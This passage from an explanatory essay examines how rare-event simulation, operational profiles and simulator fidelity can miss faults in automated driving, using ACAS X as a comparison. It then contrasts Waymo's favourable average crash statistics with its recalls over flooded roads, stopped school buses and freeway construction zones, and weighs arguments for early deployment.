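*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that missing an important failure region can produce this combination of a low estimate and a small apparent error. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), 1,000 runs almost certainly miss the second of two regions, so the estimate is about 46% too low. The paper calls this error arguably acceptable because the estimate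 still has the right order of magnitude, but it also calls for better ways to detect the error.

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. It wouldn't help here, because all 495 observed failures have the same weight, so it would equal its maximum of 495. Yang and colleagues use a version of this measure to tune their method, but warn that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

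Changing the sampling distribution helps more. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses distributions with heavier tails, which produce more samples far from the faults already found. In a test with three failure regions, the heavy-tailed version was more likely to find the third region, which a light-tailed version missed. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) gives the sampling distribution a separate component for the most probable point of every important region. This provides a mathematical guarantee of efficiency, but only if the team has found all those points.

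The defensive mixture keeps some random trips in case the search has missed a fault. But to have a good chance of seeing a missed fault as rare as the one in X, the company would need as many random trips as it would without importance sampling.

### A wrong operational profile

Every weight contains p(x), the share of real trips that x makes up. If the company has that share wrong, more simulation can't correct the estimate, because the error is in its inputs.

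The company can check those figures against its driving records. To estimate X's share to within 10%, it would need about 100 independent X trips, which it would expect to find in a million logged trips. The fleet makes a million trips a day, but trips on the same wet night are not independent, so the company needs records from many such nights.

It also has to record how often conditions occur together. If one trip in 1,000 meets standing water and one in ten is at night, multiplying the two gives one trip in 10,000 that meets both conditions. But if half of all trips through standing water happen at night, the true share is five in 10,000.

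Aviation researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. According to Katz and colleagues, designers test collision-avoidance systems on encounter models, which describe how aircraft behave when they are close together. For the models used with ACAS X, researchers collected nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted the variables jointly because some are related. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. If there is too little data, as there may be for new types of aircraft, designers have to rely on expert judgement.

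If the team is unsure how common a condition is, it can recalculate the estimate for several plausible profiles. It can reuse the same simulated trips and change only their weights, as long as the trips include enough of the relevant conditions. The delivery company could see in minutes how the variant would compare with the baseline in a wet winter. This shows how much the estimate depends on the profile, but it doesn't show which profile is right.

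### A simulator that differs from the world

If the company's simulator doesn't model reflections on water, the variant might seem to fail once in 1,000 trips in X, the same rate as the baseline. The estimate would then be 0.1 failures per million trips instead of five, and more runs would make it look more precise without correcting the error.

The company could compare the simulator with a test track. If the true failure rate in X is one in 20, the company can expect about three failures in 59 track runs. If the simulator's figure of one in 1,000 were right, three or more failures would occur in only about 3 of 100,000 sets of 59 runs. Comparing speeds and braking distances would need even fewer runs, since every run provides a measurement whether or not the van would have crashed.

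The ACAS X developers made a similar comparison using flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters with the version for large aircraft and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. Such tests include only encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. They can show that the simulator is accurate in those encounters, but its accuracy in near collisions must still be partly extrapolated. A later nine-month trial on ordinary flights across the United States led to further changes to the alerts and to how the system tracks aircraft.

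People can also behave differently than the simulation assumes. Simulations of the older system, TCAS, suggest that it reduces collision risk by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and respond to its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the one from TCAS. Katz and colleagues say TCAS can perform poorly when behaviour differs from its built-in assumptions, and that this contributed to the accident.

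Carmakers have not yet settled on a way to check their simulators. In the study by Song and colleagues, five practitioners rated 12 open questions about testing automated driving. The question of how to establish a simulator's credibility and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about systems that use a single neural network to drive. In a later workshop, practitioners said it was unclear how the published test methods ensured the quality of their simulations.

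## Robotaxis with good averages and recalled behaviours

Once a fleet carries the public, its operator can count real crashes instead of estimating them in a simulator. According to the counts Waymo publishes, its robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed five recalls over what its cars did in particular conditions, such as on flooded roads or near stopped school buses.

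### Waymo's average record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the safety data that Waymo publishes online. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
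|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates amount to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers, and about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events. The interval is about 157 to 210 for 182 crashes and 0.6 to 8.8 for three, so chance can hardly explain the gap between three and 58.

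The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The human figures come from police reports and state mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

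Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

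Waymo's data still lack several things outside researchers have asked for. Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument was mainly about deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Koopman warned about software updates, but Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each one. Zhao and colleagues call for failure rates by scenario. Waymo breaks its results down by city, severity and crash type, but not by weather or time of day, because the mileage records for human drivers lack that detail. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

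### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's defect report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

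Unlike the delivery company's variant, the Waymo car recognised the hazard but responded to it badly. It would have done well in a test of flood-water detection, so exposing the defect would have required testing what the car did next.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the driving system and software going back to March 2022. Waymo didn't trace the defect to any one update. If successive versions shared it, comparing them wouldn't have revealed it.

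On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions work only if the operator can predict where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the April restrictions were not enough.

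Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall by letter, it asked the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, a Waymo spokesperson called flooded lanes on faster roads "an area of improvement" and said the company provides over half a million trips a week.

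### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars used to stop and wait, but some began to drive on too early after a software release dated 20 August 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, explains why.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path. Only the combination of the old feature and the new predictions caused this behaviour, so engineers who tested each part separately could easily have missed it.

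Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In the same month, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA, which opened an investigation on 17 October, said the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along its other side.

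In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and found the fault. The company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of no collisions related to the fault, but it knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

The fault seems to have been rare even around school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than one encounter in 1,000 led to a citation during those seven weeks. The true failure rate was probably higher, because not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

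The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by early December, including one while a student was still crossing the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Peña as saying the November updates had improved the cars' performance to "a level better than human drivers". But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin recorded a 20th case after the fix, and Blad gives a total of 23 by late January.

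At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The November fix, which had stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the way, could not correct a human assistant's wrong answer.

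### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

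In a query, the regulator asks questions and may go on to demand a new or wider recall, but it has not found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

"A majority" of the incidents could come after the fix without the cars passing buses more often than before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 11 in the following year, most would have come after it, even though the monthly rate fell by about 80%. Waymo's reply is also incomplete, because it counts citations instead of illegal passes, and the months since March include the summer holidays. To judge the fix, outsiders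 would need to know how many times the cars encountered school buses in each period and how many times they failed to wait.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on another. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same construction zone.

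Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, three of them entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from California freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

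The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes two more recalls, filed a few days after the order became public. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes the freeway recall to 11 cases in which robotaxis entered closed lanes, and reports that Waymo had no final fix by late November.

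### Why the averages did not reveal the defects

These cases show that a fleet can have a good average and still have a defect in a particular condition. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, so it does not measure how often a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. It also excludes the freeway defect because it covers only surface streets.

The average would hardly have changed even if each of the 12 passes that led to a citation had also injured a child. Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 194, still 81% below the human benchmark.

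The cases don't show that Waymo approved the software because its averages were good. The recall reports describe what the cars did and how Waymo corrected it, but not which internal tests the releases passed. Waymo says it decides whether software is ready using a separate safety framework and a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Its tests may have lacked a suitable school bus scenario, included one that the software passed, or produced a warning that someone judged acceptable, and each explanation would call for a different correction.

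### Is a better average enough?

In a study for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for deploying self-driving cars early. According to Waymo's summary, the study found that releasing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument's main premises are that the aim is to reduce the total number of people hurt, that the cars already hurt fewer people per mile than the drivers they replace, and that people keep driving and crashing during the wait.

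Waymo's figures give a sense of how many more injury crashes a delay could lead to. Its cars had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. Human drivers covering those miles would have had about six more injury crashes a week, or more than 300 a year.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a better average does not excuse negligent behaviour in a particular situation or shifting risk onto other people. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't defend himself by pointing to 20 years without a crash, because the legal question is whether he took reasonable care around that bus. On this view, a company that replaces the driver owes the same care. Shifting risk is unfair because, if a new controller protects some people by endangering others, those in greater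 danger gain nothing from the improvement and probably never agreed to it.

At a million trips a day, the delivery company would prevent about 900 collisions on ordinary roads by releasing the variant now instead of in 90 days, but it would add about 440 in standing water at night. Kalra and Groves's reasoning favours immediate release because there would be about 460 fewer collisions overall. Under Koopman and Widen's principle, the people in the additional 440 collisions would have grounds for complaint despite the lower total.

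A defender of early release can reply that nobody knows about the fault yet. Engineers discover many faults only by operating the system, and if rare hazards are as numerous as the heavy-tail argument suggests, a company that waits until it has found them all will never release anything. In the meantime, human drivers behave negligently too, as the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin show. The charge of shifted risk also needs evidence. In Waymo's data, injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all more than 80% below the human benchmark, so there is no sign of a shift onto any of these groups as a whole. (The data don't separate children near school buses from other pedestrians.)

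Koopman and Widen could best reply that releasing the software and delaying it are seldom the only options. Once the delivery company knows about standing water, it can keep using the old grip estimate there. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars away from roads that might flood. If an operator knows of a fault and still chooses to run the software in the dangerous condition, the software's good record elsewhere doesn't make that choice reasonable.

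The two sides agree on such a restriction when it has almost no downside, but disagree when the downside is significant. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles. If the cars drive evenly through the day and week, the pause would have removed about 2% of the fleet's driving. If human drivers had covered those miles and crashed at Austin's benchmark rate, there would have been roughly one more injury crash every ten weeks.

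In January 2026, the district was still asking Waymo to stop operating during those hours. Under Kalra and Groves's reasoning, Waymo would compare that extra crash with the expected number of children hurt near buses, and keep the cars running if the second number were smaller. Under Koopman and Widen's principle, if passing the buses was negligent, Waymo would keep the cars off the road during those hours until it could show that they wait for stopped buses, even if the pause led to more injuries overall.
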